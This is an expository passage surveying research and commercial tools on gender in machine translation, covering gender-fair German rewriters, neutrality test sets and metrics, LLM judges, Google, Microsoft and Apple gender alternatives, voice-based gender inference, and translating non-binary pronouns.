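Rules like those behind the English rewriters are much harder to write for languages with grammatical gender. In German, "Leiter" can mean a leader or a ladder, and the two meanings have to be told apart before a rule can change the word. Amrhein and colleagues report that when other researchers applied the method of Vanmassenhove and colleagues to Spanish, the resulting model did not distinguish between people and objects.

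Their own German rewriter does not need such rules. It produces what they call gender-fair language, which marks all genders explicitly, rather than neutral language, which marks none. German writers often do this by joining the masculine and feminine forms with a symbol, as in "Lehrer:innen" for teachers. The rewriter is meant to turn "Lehrer" into such a form, so it needs pairs of sentences that differ only in that respect.

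As in their English experiment, Amrhein and colleagues began with web text that already contained the desired forms. They made it gendered by translating each sentence into English and back into German with two existing translation systems, rather than by applying rules. "Lehrer:innen" becomes "teachers" in English, which carries no gender, so the system that translates it back has to add one. In a sample of 100 sentences, about 90 percent of the gender-fair forms came back as masculine. The systems' usual masculine default thus produced a biased sentence to pair with each original.

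Translating a sentence twice also changes words that have nothing to do with gender. To keep the rewriter from learning those changes, the researchers took only the gendered words from the retranslated sentence and inserted them into the original. This gave them 8.8 million pairs, and they added sentences that needed no change.

The pairs contained too few singular gender-fair forms, which are much less common than plural ones, so the researchers had a German language model write more sentences with singular forms. The biased halves of the pairs were also nearly all masculine, which would have given the rewriter few feminine words to learn from. To fix this, the researchers trained the English–German system further on sentences tagged by gender. With the feminine tag, the share of masculine forms fell from 90 to 36 percent.

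On newspaper sentences from the 1990s, the rewriter had a lower word error rate than an elaborate rule-based system, and people who compared its output with the original text rated the output more gender-fair. However, the rewriter scored better on the test if it changed references to specific, real people as well as to people in general. A translation system that did the same would discard gender stated in the source.

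The method would be difficult to adapt to neutral phrasing. A simple search can find "Lehrer:innen" by its colon, but "Menschen in Rente" has no such marker. Many neutral phrases would also come back unchanged after translation into English and back. "Personale docente" becomes "teaching staff" in English and may well return as "personale docente", which leaves no biased version to learn from.

### Test sets with two kinds of sentence

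GeNTE, an English–Italian test set that Piergentili and colleagues created, has two halves so that a system can't do well by neutralising everything. In 750 sentences, the English source has no gender cue, and the translation should be neutral. The other 750 have a cue, as in "I would like the Minister to comment on this point, if she can", and the translation should express the gender indicated. mGeNTE adds German, Spanish and Greek, with 1,500 sentences for each language.

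All the sentences come from the European Parliament's proceedings, where formal language makes neutral phrasing easier to accept. Each has two human translations, one gendered and one neutral. The researchers changed some references to men into references to women to balance the sentences with gender cues. They also edited sentences that mentioned several people so that the references in each sentence should be translated as all gendered or all neutral. The test sets therefore don't measure whether a system can use neutral wording for one person and keep another's gender in the same sentence.

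For 200 of the Italian sentences, three translators independently wrote neutral versions. Their wording was identical in only about 14 percent of cases. One translator rendered "all my colleagues" as "the other members", another as "each colleague", and the third as "all the people I work with". Two of the three gave up on a sentence about a woman whose sister is a Commissioner. This variety makes automatic scoring difficult, because a correct neutral translation may share few words with any one human version.

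### Scoring neutrality

Standard translation metrics compare a system's output with a human reference. Piergentili tested whether these metrics could detect neutrality by scoring each output against both a gendered and a neutral reference and checking which one it was closer to. The outputs came from two commercial systems, DeepL and Amazon Translate. Both had produced gendered translations for all but one of the 100 sentences that left gender open, so Piergentili had to edit neutral phrases into their output to create neutral translations to score.

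BLEU, a metric that counts matching word sequences, correctly identified the neutral translations 52 to 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. The best traditional metric reached about 65 percent. Newer metrics such as COMET, which use a neural network to compare meanings, gave neutral translations higher average scores against the gendered references than against the neutral ones. These metrics are meant to ignore differences in wording, such as that between "la cittadinanza" (the citizenry) and "i cittadini" (the citizens, masculine), which mean almost the same thing.

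Metrics that score a translation without a reference translation have a similar problem. *FairQE* (2026) reports that they generally fail to favour neutral translations into German, Spanish and Italian when the source has no gender cue. A developer who uses such a metric to choose between candidate translations could discard the neutral ones.

One alternative is a classifier that labels a sentence as gendered or neutral. To train one for Italian, Piergentili and colleagues started with about 200 sets of three expressions, such as "i vicini", "le vicine" and "il vicinato" (the male neighbours, the female neighbours and the neighbourhood). They used GPT-3.5 to write matching sentences around each set, then rewrite them with more varied structures. The training set had about 240,000 sentences. Judging from a sample, about 40 percent of the rewritten sentences contained errors in their gendered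 forms.

Despite the noise, the classifier labelled 90 percent of the DeepL sentences and 87 percent of the Amazon ones correctly, compared with 78 percent for the best traditional metric. But it works only for Italian, and because it doesn't take the English source as input, it can't detect whether a masculine word reflects a "he" or was chosen by the translation system without evidence.

A general-purpose language model can do both jobs. *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on four versions of a prompt, using instructions and eight worked examples. The versions differed in whether they included the source as well as the translation, and in whether the model had to list every phrase that refers to a person and label its gender before giving a verdict.

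Listing the phrases first made the verdicts more accurate. This step helps with words like the Spanish "víctimas" (victims), which counts as neutral because it is grammatically feminine even when the victims are men. On the human translations in mGeNTE, OpenAI's GPT-4o distinguished gendered from neutral text with 95 percent accuracy in German and 91 percent in Italian. The classifier reached 81 percent in Italian. GPT-4o was less accurate when it also had to decide whether the gender matched the source.

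Savoldi and colleagues then checked this kind of judge on 1,000 machine translations that native speakers had labelled by hand:

| Judge | Italian | Spanish | German | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 87% | 90% | 84% | 88% |

About one in nine of the judge's verdicts is wrong in German and Greek, so small differences between systems in those languages may come from the judge's errors. The scoring is also strict, because a single gendered phrase makes the whole sentence count as gendered.

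The judge also doesn't assess the quality of a neutral translation. In one of Piergentili's examples, a system translated "actors", meaning key players, as "persone" (people), which is neutral but too vague to be acceptable. A system could raise its neutrality score by making everything vaguer, so meaning needs to be checked separately.

### Prompting works better for recognising than for writing

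A developer can ask a language model directly for a neutral translation. In an earlier experiment, Piergentili and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to produce neutral Italian translations of sentences that did not specify a person's gender. Human experts judged 740 of its 1,080 translations, or 69 percent, to be fully neutral.

Savoldi and colleagues tested five open-weight models on all of mGeNTE. In their fullest prompt, they told the model to use gendered language if the source clearly indicated gender and neutral language otherwise. They recommended neutral synonyms, collective nouns and rephrasing, and ruled out masculine generics, neomorphemes and double forms such as "the male and female professors". They also included two gendered and two neutral translations as examples. The model had to label each source sentence "gendered" or "neutral" before translating it, so the researchers could assess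 whether it recognised when a neutral translation was needed separately from whether it produced one.

The table gives each model's F1 score for the labels, averaged over the four languages, and its position in producing neutral translations.

| Model | Labelling the source (F1) | Producing neutral translations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.91 | Best overall |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | Next best in Spanish and Italian |
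| Phi 4 14B | 0.88 | Next best in German and Greek |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.92 | Behind these three |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | Behind these three |

When the source had a gender cue, the models consistently used the correct gendered forms. They failed far more often when the source left gender open, by giving it a gendered translation. Often a model labelled such a sentence "neutral" and then translated it with masculine or feminine words. For most models and languages, the translation matched a "neutral" label less often than expected by chance. The main exceptions were Qwen in Spanish and German and Phi 4 in German.

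Models that were good at labelling were not necessarily good at neutral translation. Phi 4 had its lowest labelling score in Greek, 0.83, yet ranked second at translating neutrally into Greek.

The models produced neutral translations least often in Italian and Greek. They translated less well into Greek in general, which may explain the Greek result, but their Italian was otherwise about as good as their Spanish. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that inclusive language is more widespread in German, which would give models more examples to learn from. German sentences also have fewer gendered words to remove, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Spanish has almost as many as Italian and the models translated neutrally into Spanish more often.

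To find out why the two abilities come apart, Savoldi and colleagues examined Qwen 2.5 72B. They estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the output with the score

contribution of word *i* = | **e**ᵢ · ∇ᵢ*L* |

where **e**ᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, *L* is the model's total score for the output it produced, and ∇ᵢ*L* measures how *L* would change if those numbers changed slightly.

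When Qwen labelled an open sentence, the instructions contributed most and the source sentence very little. When it labelled a sentence with a gender cue, words such as "he" and "her" were often among the main contributors. The researchers infer that the model checks for such words and defaults to a neutral label if there are none. This shallow form of recognition works well on these test sentences, where the cues are explicit.

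The examples and the list of strategies in the prompt contributed most to neutral translations. The model's label "neutral" contributed about equally whether the translation that followed was neutral or gendered, so the label did not guide the wording. Removing the list of strategies and the opening instruction that cast the models as specialists in neutral language also led all of them to produce fewer neutral translations. Llama 3.3 70B fell to the level of the small models.

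All five models date from 2024. Far more capable ones have since replaced them, so the results probably overstate how often a current model would fail.

### Steering individual neurons

A prompt doesn't change the model's internal associations. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) describes attempts to control gender by switching off parts of the network. In the experiments, two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, rewrote English sentences rather than translating them.

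They first ran masculine, feminine and neutral sentences through each model and recorded how strongly every neuron responded. To find neurons specific to one gender *g*, they compared each neuron's response to sentences of that gender with its response to all the others, using three measures:

*d* = (μ_g − μ_rest) / √[(σ²_g + σ²_rest) / 2]

Δ = log[*p*_g / (1 − *p*_g)] − log[*p*_rest / (1 − *p*_rest)]

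*r* = (μ_g − μ_rest) / |μ_rest|

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation, and *p* is the share of words for which the activation is positive. The first measure gives the difference in mean activation relative to its usual variation, the second compares how often the neuron is active, and the third gives the difference as a proportion. A neuron belongs to the gender for which its combined score is highest, if it also passes a set of thresholds. Most qualifying neurons were in the first few layers.

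To produce neutral text, You and colleagues prompted the model to rewrite a sentence neutrally with its masculine and feminine neurons switched off, and compared the result with the same prompt and no intervention. For Qwen on the larger of two datasets, the share of neutral terms among all words rose by 0.22 percentage points, or about one extra neutral word in every 450. In the other three combinations of model and dataset, the share stayed the same or fell slightly.

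In one of the four tests, an existing method, LAPE, raised neutral terms by 5.81 points, compared with 0.22 for the new method, but LAPE lowered them in the other three. The new method's main advantage is that it disturbs the text less.

Human ratings were more encouraging. Two annotators judged that 85 and 87 percent of the ordinary rewrites had the intended gender, counting masculine, feminine and neutral targets together. With the intervention, the figures rose to 99 and 94 percent. One annotator found that the rewrites preserved the meaning slightly more often with the intervention, but the other's figure for preserved meaning fell from 93 to 86 percent.

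Neutral forms were the hardest to control even in English, where they are often single words such as "they" and "person". Switching off masculine and feminine neurons might make a model less likely to write "i professori", but the model would still have to produce "il personale docente" and make the rest of the sentence fit.

### What an e-learning company wanted

Piergentili also worked with Piazza Copernico, an Italian e-learning company, on a tool to help its staff write neutral course material. The project covered rewriting within Italian, which involves the same phrasing problems as translation. In its experiments, language models had particular difficulty identifying which sentences needed neutralising. A small dedicated classifier gave more balanced results, so a company may do better with one program to find gendered sentences and another to rewrite them.

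Piergentili asked a manager, a developer and a content designer what such a tool should do, and drew three design priorities from their answers. Users should stay in control of the wording, the tool should explain its suggestions, and it should work with the company's existing authoring software. User control suits this task because three professional translators seldom choose the same words. A tool that offered several neutral versions would let an author choose between a collective noun and a relative clause, or keep the original if neither had the right meaning.

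## The case for stating a gender: user choice and inferred gender

Rarrick and colleagues give three English translations of the Turkish sentence "Babası vasiyetinde arabayı ona bıraktı": "Her father left her the car in his will", "His father left him the car in his will" and "Their father left them the car in his will". Only the neutral version adds nothing about the heir's gender, but its "them" could mean several children sharing a car, while "ona" refers to one person. Either gendered version makes it clear that there is one heir.

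The person using the translator often knows the gender that the source text leaves out. Someone writing to a cousin about a will knows whether the car went to a son or a daughter, and would normally write "his" or "her" in English. The inclination to state a gender is stronger in Italian, which marks it on so many words. A doctor who wants her biography to call her "la dottoressa" gains nothing from a translation that calls her a member of the medical staff. Readers can also need to know a person's gender, for instance to address a reply correctly.

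A stated gender only helps if it is right, so the case for stating one depends on where the gender comes from. A system can offer alternatives and let the user choose, which settles the gender without the system having to infer it. It can also infer the gender from the context or the speaker's voice, which saves the user from having to choose but can produce the wrong gender without anyone noticing.

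Offering alternative translations works only if somebody knows the gender of the person described and makes the choice. Someone reading a translated news article usually doesn't know whether the doctor in it is a man or a woman, and when a website translates its pages automatically, nobody is there to choose.

### What correcting the masculine default costs

In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi and colleagues measured how much editing a single default translation leaves for people who need feminine forms. They used Google Translate to translate English sentences from Wikipedia biographies and TED talks, in samples of 250. The 88 participants were 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students. One participant corrected each translation to make the person in it feminine, and another corrected it to make the person masculine. Each participant did equal amounts of both kinds of editing, so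 differences in editing speed should roughly cancel out.

The table gives the total editing time for each sample in hours and minutes, and the number of sentences that needed any change.

| Sample (250 sentences) | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edited, feminine | Edited, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biographies with a gender cue | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, TED speakers on themselves, no cue | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
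| Italian, biographies, no cue | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, biographies, no cue | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| German, biographies, no cue | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, biographies, no cue (students) | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took 116 percent more time than the masculine ones (about 35 seconds per sentence against 16) and 220 percent more editing, measured as edits relative to sentence length. Most masculine versions needed no editing because Google Translate had already chosen masculine forms. The gap was smallest when the English contained a cue such as "she", but even then the feminine versions took 36 percent longer. Automatic measures of gender bias did not accurately reflect these differences in effort.

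Because the instructions required a masculine or a feminine result, the study doesn't show how many people would have been content with a neutral one. It does show that a woman who wants feminine forms spends extra time correcting the masculine default. A button that produced the feminine version would remove most of that work, if it appeared for the sentence she was translating.

### Google's two designs

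In 2018, Google introduced such a feature for sentences from Turkish into English and for single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes three steps for the Turkish sentences. First, a classifier decided whether the sentence left gender open. Turkish often omits the pronoun "o", so searching for it would have missed sentences such as "Biliyor mu?", which can mean either "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google trained the classifier on thousands of sentences labelled by people, and estimated that about 10 percent of Turkish queries qualified for two translations.

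The system then produced a feminine and a masculine translation and compared them. If they differed in anything except gender, even slightly in wording, the user saw only the default translation.

Many good pairs failed that check because the system had worded the two versions independently. Johnson (2020) reported in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* that the feature failed to appear for up to 40 percent of eligible queries. Google also needed a new classifier and new labelled data for every source language.

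The 2020 design translates the sentence once. If the English contains a gender that the source did not specify, a rewriter produces the version with the other gender, and the system then checks that nothing else changed. Google built the rewriter's training data by swapping pronouns in English sentences, and used a language model to resolve ambiguous ones, as Sun and colleagues did for their neutral rewriter. Google's rewriter produced the requested gender correctly 99 percent of the time.

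Google evaluated the whole feature with a measure called bias reduction:

bias reduction = (*b*_old − *b*_new) / *b*_old

Here *b* is the share of translations that choose a gender the source leaves open. If *b* falls from 90 to 45 percent, the bias reduction is 50 percent. The new design raised bias reduction for Turkish from 60 to 95 percent, and reached at least 90 percent for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, which Google added at the same time. When the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97 percent of the time. Displaying both versions counts fully toward bias reduction, whether or not the user looks at the second one.

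### Microsoft's preference for accuracy over coverage

Offering alternatives is harder in Spanish or Italian than in English because more words have to change together. In *GATE*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023) tried Google's feature on two English sentences in March 2023. For "The director was astonished by the response of the community", it offered only a masculine translation of "director". For "I'd rather be a nurse than a lawyer", it offered two translations that varied the lawyer's gender but kept the nurse feminine.

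Microsoft launched its own feature in Bing that month, for translating English into Spanish, French and Italian. *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (Microsoft, 2023) outlines the method, which begins with a program that works out which words refer to the same person. In "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby", it links "her" to the lawyer, so the lawyer has to be feminine in French and only the driver's gender is open.

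The rewriter looks up the masculine and feminine variants of each word in the translation, combines them into candidate sentences and discards the ungrammatical ones. A translation model then scores the remaining candidates as translations of the English source. If none scores close to the original translation, the user sees only the original.

Rarrick and colleagues measured the rewriter's precision, the share of the alternatives it offered that were correct, and its recall, the share of all eligible sentences for which it offered a correct alternative. Across the three languages, precision was between 91 and 97 percent and recall was between 27 and 50 percent. Recall was low partly because the rewriter skipped sentences longer than 20 words to keep the service fast.

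They also translated 200 of the English sentences into Spanish with Microsoft's system and had annotators judge the alternatives. Precision was 97 percent and recall was 41 percent. An unnamed competing online system had similar precision but a recall of 14 percent. The researchers had chosen varied and difficult sentences, so recall on everyday text was probably higher.

A company has good reason to prefer precision, since users notice a bad alternative but not a missing one. But when an alternative is missing, the guessed gender stays in place, which is the problem the feature is meant to solve.

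### How the alternatives multiply

In each translation they offer, these designs give the same gender to everyone whose gender is unknown. For "The secretary was angry with the boss", the user gets one Spanish version in which both people are men and one in which both are women. Neither is correct if the secretary is a man and the boss is a woman.

Covering every combination requires *g*ⁿ versions, where *n* is the number of people whose gender is open and *g* is the number of options for each:

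| People | Masculine or feminine | Masculine, feminine or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 |

Nobody wants to read through eight versions of a sentence to find the right one. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, describe a method developed at Apple that avoids the list. The system writes a single translation and gives both forms wherever the gender matters:

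> (El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

Choosing freely from three pairs would produce eight sentences, half of them ungrammatical, such as "el secretario estaba enojada". The system therefore links each pair to a person in the English sentence. The first two pairs belong to the secretary and the third to the boss. An interface could then ask for one choice per person and fill in the rest, so a sentence about three people would require three choices instead of a search through eight translations.

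The translation model learns to write each pair as a masculine phrase and a feminine phrase with special markers before, between and after them. It learns the links through attention, the mechanism that determines how much each source word influences the next word of the output. Garg and colleagues added a term to the quantity that the model minimises in training:

*L* = *L*_translation − (λ/*k*) × Σ log *P*(*m*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

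The sentence has *k* pairs, and *P*(*m*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) is the share of attention the model places on the correct English word *a*ᵢ when it writes the middle marker *m*ᵢ of pair *i*. The constant λ sets how much the links count relative to the translation. Placing more attention on the correct word lowers *L*, so the model learns to link "enojado / enojada" to "secretary" as it writes the pair. Once trained, it produces the links as it translates, without a second program.

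Ordinary translated text contains no such pairs, so Garg and colleagues added them automatically. They detected the people whose gender was ambiguous, produced an all-masculine and an all-feminine version of each human translation, and merged the two. The table gives the results for the model trained on this data. Precision and recall measure whether the system offered alternatives for the right sentences, and the last column gives the share of pairs linked to the right person.

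| From English into | Precision | Recall | Correct links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.3% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Italian | 93.7% | 89.4% | 94.6% |
| Portuguese | 92.2% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| French | 87.3% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| German | 86.7% | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| Russian | 80.7% | 77.2% | 91.0% |

These figures are not comparable with Microsoft's, which also required the wording to be right. Garg and colleagues made a direct comparison by testing the program that prepared their training data on Microsoft's rewriting task. When changing masculine Spanish to feminine, their program had higher recall than Microsoft's (69 percent versus 40 percent) but lower precision (90 percent versus 95 percent). The gap in precision was wider in Italian, at 79 percent versus Microsoft's 91 percent.

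The wording of the pairs is the weaker part of the system. Only 38 to 62 percent of the pairs the translation model wrote matched those in the human reference, though much of the shortfall probably comes from harmless differences in translation. When the data-preparation program started from the reference translation, 79 to 88 percent of its pairs matched.

### Fairslator and the products now available

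Fairslator is a web tool that works with any translation system. It looks for places where the source text leaves the translation ambiguous, asks the user what they meant and rewrites the translation to match. It asks about forms of address as well as gender, since German, for example, has formal and informal words for "you". It supports translation from English into German, French, Czech and Irish.

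Its creator describes the present version as a proof of concept. *The past and future of Fairslator* (Měchura, 2026) sets out a plan to rebuild it, with support from the University of Vienna, as an open-source library that could cover any language pair. The new version will first analyse the source and the translation and match up the people in them. It will then compare the sentence pair with a catalogue of patterns typical of biased translations, generate questions and possible rewrites, and change the translation according to the user's answers. Outside contributors will be able to add languages.

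Měchura also wants to spare professional translators repetitive corrections. At present, a translator who decides that a person is a woman has to change the article, noun and adjective by hand, which is the kind of work that *What the Harm?* timed. With Fairslator's prepared rewrites, one click would make all these changes. The plan gives no accuracy figures.

The companies' announcements and Měchura's plan list these language pairs:

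| Product | Languages | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English; English into Spanish; single words from English into French, Italian and Portuguese | Feminine and masculine versions |
| Bing Translator | English into Spanish, French and Italian | Feminine and masculine versions |
| Fairslator | English into German, French, Czech and Irish | A question, then a rewrite |

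Měchura counts Apple, DeepL and Amazon among the companies with features for changing gender or form of address, but the DeepL and Amazon features cited here concern formality. Google and Microsoft describe no neutral option. An undated Google help page describes "feminine and masculine translations" for single words in several languages and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. Google lists the two versions alphabetically, which puts the feminine first in English, and saving one saves both. Users can instead ask a general-purpose language model for a neutral translation.

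### Inference from context and voice

Some inferences about gender come from reading the source correctly. A system that makes the lawyer feminine when translating "The lawyer met her driver" is following a gender cue, as the conditions for neutral translation also require. Researchers disagree about evidence that only correlates with gender. Rarrick and colleagues accept a name as evidence only if it belongs to a well-known public figure, and Garg and colleagues use only the grammar of the sentence.

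In speech, the speaker's voice is another source of evidence about gender. In September 2026 the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Indore announced HGAST, a tool that corrects translations of spoken English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. Men and women both say "I went" in English, but in Hindi a man uses the verb form "gaya" and a woman "gayi". Translation systems often give women the masculine form.

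HGAST works on the output of an existing system, which does not need retraining. According to Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026), the tool detects the speaker's gender from the voice, finds the verb that should agree with it, uses a language model to substitute the right form from a controlled set, and checks that the meaning and grammar have otherwise stayed the same. Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) reports accuracy for female speakers of up to 98.88 percent in Hindi and 100 percent in Marathi.

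Those figures are impressive for the people whom the masculine default serves worst. Accuracy for women alone is a limited test, however, because a system that gave every speaker feminine verbs would score 100 percent. The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed among speakers. If the tool mistakes a woman's low voice for a man's, it will probably give her masculine verbs throughout the conversation.

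Sun and colleagues reject inferring pronouns in principle, so higher accuracy would not answer their objection. The right form depends on how someone identifies, not how they sound. Conti, Fucci and colleagues likewise warn in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* that speech translation can misgender people through assumptions about voice as well as through masculine defaults.

Speakers could state their gender instead. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) describes a model for translating English into Spanish and Italian that lets speakers select a masculine or feminine mode, or use an "Auto" mode that infers gender from their voice. The model's average gender accuracy was above 90 percent on a standard test of speech translation. The paper acknowledges that voice is not a reliable guide for everyone, including transgender people and children.

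For a speaker who uses masculine or feminine forms, a setting chosen once is better than a guess. It takes a few seconds, works for any voice, and respects the principle that Sun and colleagues defend. It cannot help when the speaker is talking about someone else, and neither can voice detection, because a speaker's pitch doesn't indicate the gender of "my doctor".

### Do two options reinforce a binary?

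A feature that offers only "he" and "she" implies that they cover every case. A non-binary person who uses neither gets two wrong translations instead of one. Google left non-binary gender out of its 2018 launch, and its help page describes only two versions.

Defenders of user choice can reply that this limit is specific to these products, since a menu could also offer a neutral version. The GPT-4 rewriter that Rarrick and colleagues tested in 2024 produces all-feminine, all-masculine and all-neutral English versions side by side. Their test set also includes mixed combinations, so a sentence about two people of unknown gender can have nine correct versions. They leave out the neutral version when English has no common word for it, as with "niece" and "nephew", since few people use "nibling".

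A neutral version would also make a better default. When a system cannot produce reliable alternatives, or nobody is there to choose between them, Google's and Microsoft's designs fall back on a single translation in which the gender is a guess. If the neutral version came first, users who knew the person's gender could still select a gendered version, and the system would not have to guess for everyone else.

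That is practical in English, where the three versions differ mostly in pronouns and verbs. Garg and colleagues suggest that their method could be extended to neutral forms with suitable data, but this would be harder in Italian. Their pairs work only if the words around them stay the same, but replacing "i nuovi professori" with a collective noun also makes the verb singular, and using a relative clause means restructuring the whole sentence. A developer could generate the neutral Italian separately, but that would bring back the mismatched wording of Google's 2018 design.

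## The case for forms that name non-binary people

A neutral translation avoids calling a non-binary person a man or a woman, but the reader doesn't learn that the person is neither. Ártemis López, who studies screen translation, therefore objects that neutral wording can hide or erase non-binary people. López distinguishes indirect non-binary language, which avoids marking gender by using words the language already has, from direct non-binary language, which makes the identity visible through new or repurposed words (summarised in Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem, *Dutch audience perceptions of human and machine-translated pronouns*, 2026).

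The difference shows in the sentence "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", where "they" is the pronoun Liam uses. German has no established equivalent. When Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023), in *What about em?*, asked German speakers to translate the sentence, their answers included these two:

| Approach | German | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Liam erhielt eine gute Note und war deshalb froh | Liam received a good grade and was therefore happy |
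| Direct | Liam hat eine gute Note bekommen, deswegen freut dey sich | Liam got a good grade, so "dey" is happy |

The indirect version contains no error, but most readers will assume that Liam is a man. The neopronoun "dey" in the direct version prevents that assumption. If a translation should keep the gender that the source expresses, it should keep "they" as a person's chosen pronoun just as it should keep "she", because omitting either one loses information.

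Languages with grammatical gender also need new endings, called neomorphemes. In Italian, "amici" means male friends or friends in general, and "amiche" means female friends. Some writers replace the ending with an asterisk ("amic\*"). Others use the phonetic symbol schwa, "ə", in the singular and a similar symbol, "ɜ", in the plural ("amicɜ").

### Why indirect forms are easier to adopt

The usual reply is that readers accept indirect forms more widely and that these forms need no new grammar. López agrees that mainstream audiences may find them less controversial. In *From Binary Defaults to Contextual Bias*, Lardelli (2026) reports that Italian institutions and many academics resist the schwa and the asterisk because they think these symbols damage the structure of the language. Resistance varies by country, however, and inclusive writing has some official support in Germany, Austria and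 Switzerland, where the debate has moved on to symbols that include non-binary people.

Gender-neutral forms are hard to fit into Italian grammar. A schwa works easily where the masculine and feminine differ only in the last vowel, so "ragazzo" and "ragazza" (boy and girl) become "ragazzə". But "scrittore" and "scrittrice" (writer) have different suffixes, so anyone coining a neutral form has to build it on one of them. Object pronouns are harder still. "Lo" and "la" (him and her) can become "lə", but "gli" and "le" (to him and to her) have no shared stem, and using "lə" for them too would blur the distinction between direct and indirect objects. The plural article has two competing neutral forms, "lɜ" and "ɜ".

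Direct forms also require knowing more about the person. Many non-binary people use "he" or "she", some use several sets of pronouns, and some use different pronouns at work than among friends. A system that gave every non-binary person the same neopronoun would misgender many of them. The case for direct forms is therefore strongest when the source text or the user states the person's pronouns.

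New forms do not necessarily make a text harder to understand. Lardelli cites a study in which people took a translated referee test for quadball, a team sport, and inclusive forms did not slow them down or reduce their comprehension. Daems and colleagues cite a similar result for Dutch newspaper articles, which readers understood equally well with either of two non-binary pronouns. Readers liked an article less when it used the more conspicuous pronoun, unless it explained that the person was non-binary and used that pronoun.

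### The harms that non-binary people described

For *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) asked 19 non-binary people who knew something about AI to try three language tools and describe any harms they could foresee. The tools were one that finds names in a text, one that identifies which words refer to the same person, and Google Translate. For each tool, at least about 84 percent of participants could think of a bad outcome for non-binary people, and they rated the harms from translation as the most severe.

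They were mainly concerned about misgendering (using gendered words that do not match a person's identity) and erasure (obscuring or denying that identity). In one of their examples, a medical translation uses masculine words for a non-binary person who could become pregnant, so a doctor might prescribe a drug without asking about pregnancy. They also warned that mistranslated evidence could lead to a refused visa or a wrongful conviction.

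Neutral wording would prevent some of these harms but not all. One respondent gave the example of the Thai word "kathoey", an accepted term for trans people, which the translation turned into the derogatory "ladyboy". Leaving out the person's gender would remove the insult but also the word's meaning, so the translation needs a respectful term for the identity.

The questions were about possible harms, so the answers show what could go wrong but not how often it does. All but two of the respondents were white, and most lived in the United States. Dev and colleagues intended the survey mainly to test its design.

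They also looked at why systems handle these forms badly. English Wikipedia contained more than 15 million instances of "he" and 4.8 million of "she", but only about 4,500 of "xe", most of which referred to an organisation of that name. "They" appeared 4.9 million times, but many of those were plural. A model trained on such text has almost no examples of neopronouns to learn from.

Dev and colleagues then tested BERT, an early language model from Google, on pairs of sentences like "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment. \_\_\_ was feeling sick." The first sentence supplied Alex's pronoun and BERT had to fill the gap. It chose "he" after "his" 86 percent of the time, "she" after "her" 79 percent and "they" after "their" 52 percent. It never produced the right neopronoun. The verb "was" may have made BERT less likely to choose "they", but it cannot explain the failure on "xe" and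 "ze".

### Commercial systems in 2023

Lauscher and colleagues tested how Google Translate, Bing and DeepL handled eight sets of English pronouns. Besides "he", "she" and "they", the team tested the neopronouns "xe" and "ey", the noun-based "vam", an emoji and the number 0, since some people use pronouns of these kinds to express other aspects of their identity. They put each set into 20 sentences, half adapted from WinoMT and half simpler ones about people called Olivia and Liam. Native speakers then judged the translations into Danish, Farsi (which DeepL did not offer), French, German and Italian.

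The systems almost always translated "he", "she" and "they". They copied "xe", "ey" and "vam" unchanged in about 58 percent of cases, the emoji in 68 percent and the number in 74 percent. Copying can be reasonable because it keeps the pronoun the person uses, but the systems often treated the copied word as a name or part of a noun. "Olivia found eir ring" became "Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring" in German, as though "Eir" were a type of ring.

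When the systems did translate "xe" or "ey", they produced a masculine or feminine pronoun 56 percent of the time. The systems did better with "they". When the output contained an existing singular pronoun, it was neutral in 65 percent of cases and gendered in the other 35 percent. However, only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical.

Danish has a recent gender-neutral pronoun, "hen". Lauscher and colleagues put it into Danish versions of their sentences and translated them into English. The systems wrote "he" in about 72 percent of cases and never wrote "they". The lack of an equivalent cannot explain this result, because English has singular "they".

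These figures describe systems from several years ago, before language models were widely used for translation. The accompanying survey of what people want is probably less dated. Lauscher and colleagues asked fewer than 50 people, recruited through queer groups, how a system should translate their own or their friends' pronouns. The most popular answer was a pronoun in the target language that people associate with the same identity. But many also chose options that avoid gender, such as leaving out the pronoun, and no option had general support.

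Some participants who used "they" in English gave only a gendered pronoun, such as "er" (he), in their own language. A system that always translated "they" as "dey" would therefore use the wrong pronoun for some of the people it was meant to help. Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users choose how pronouns are treated, so that people who want direct forms can have them, and using wording without gender when that choice is impossible.

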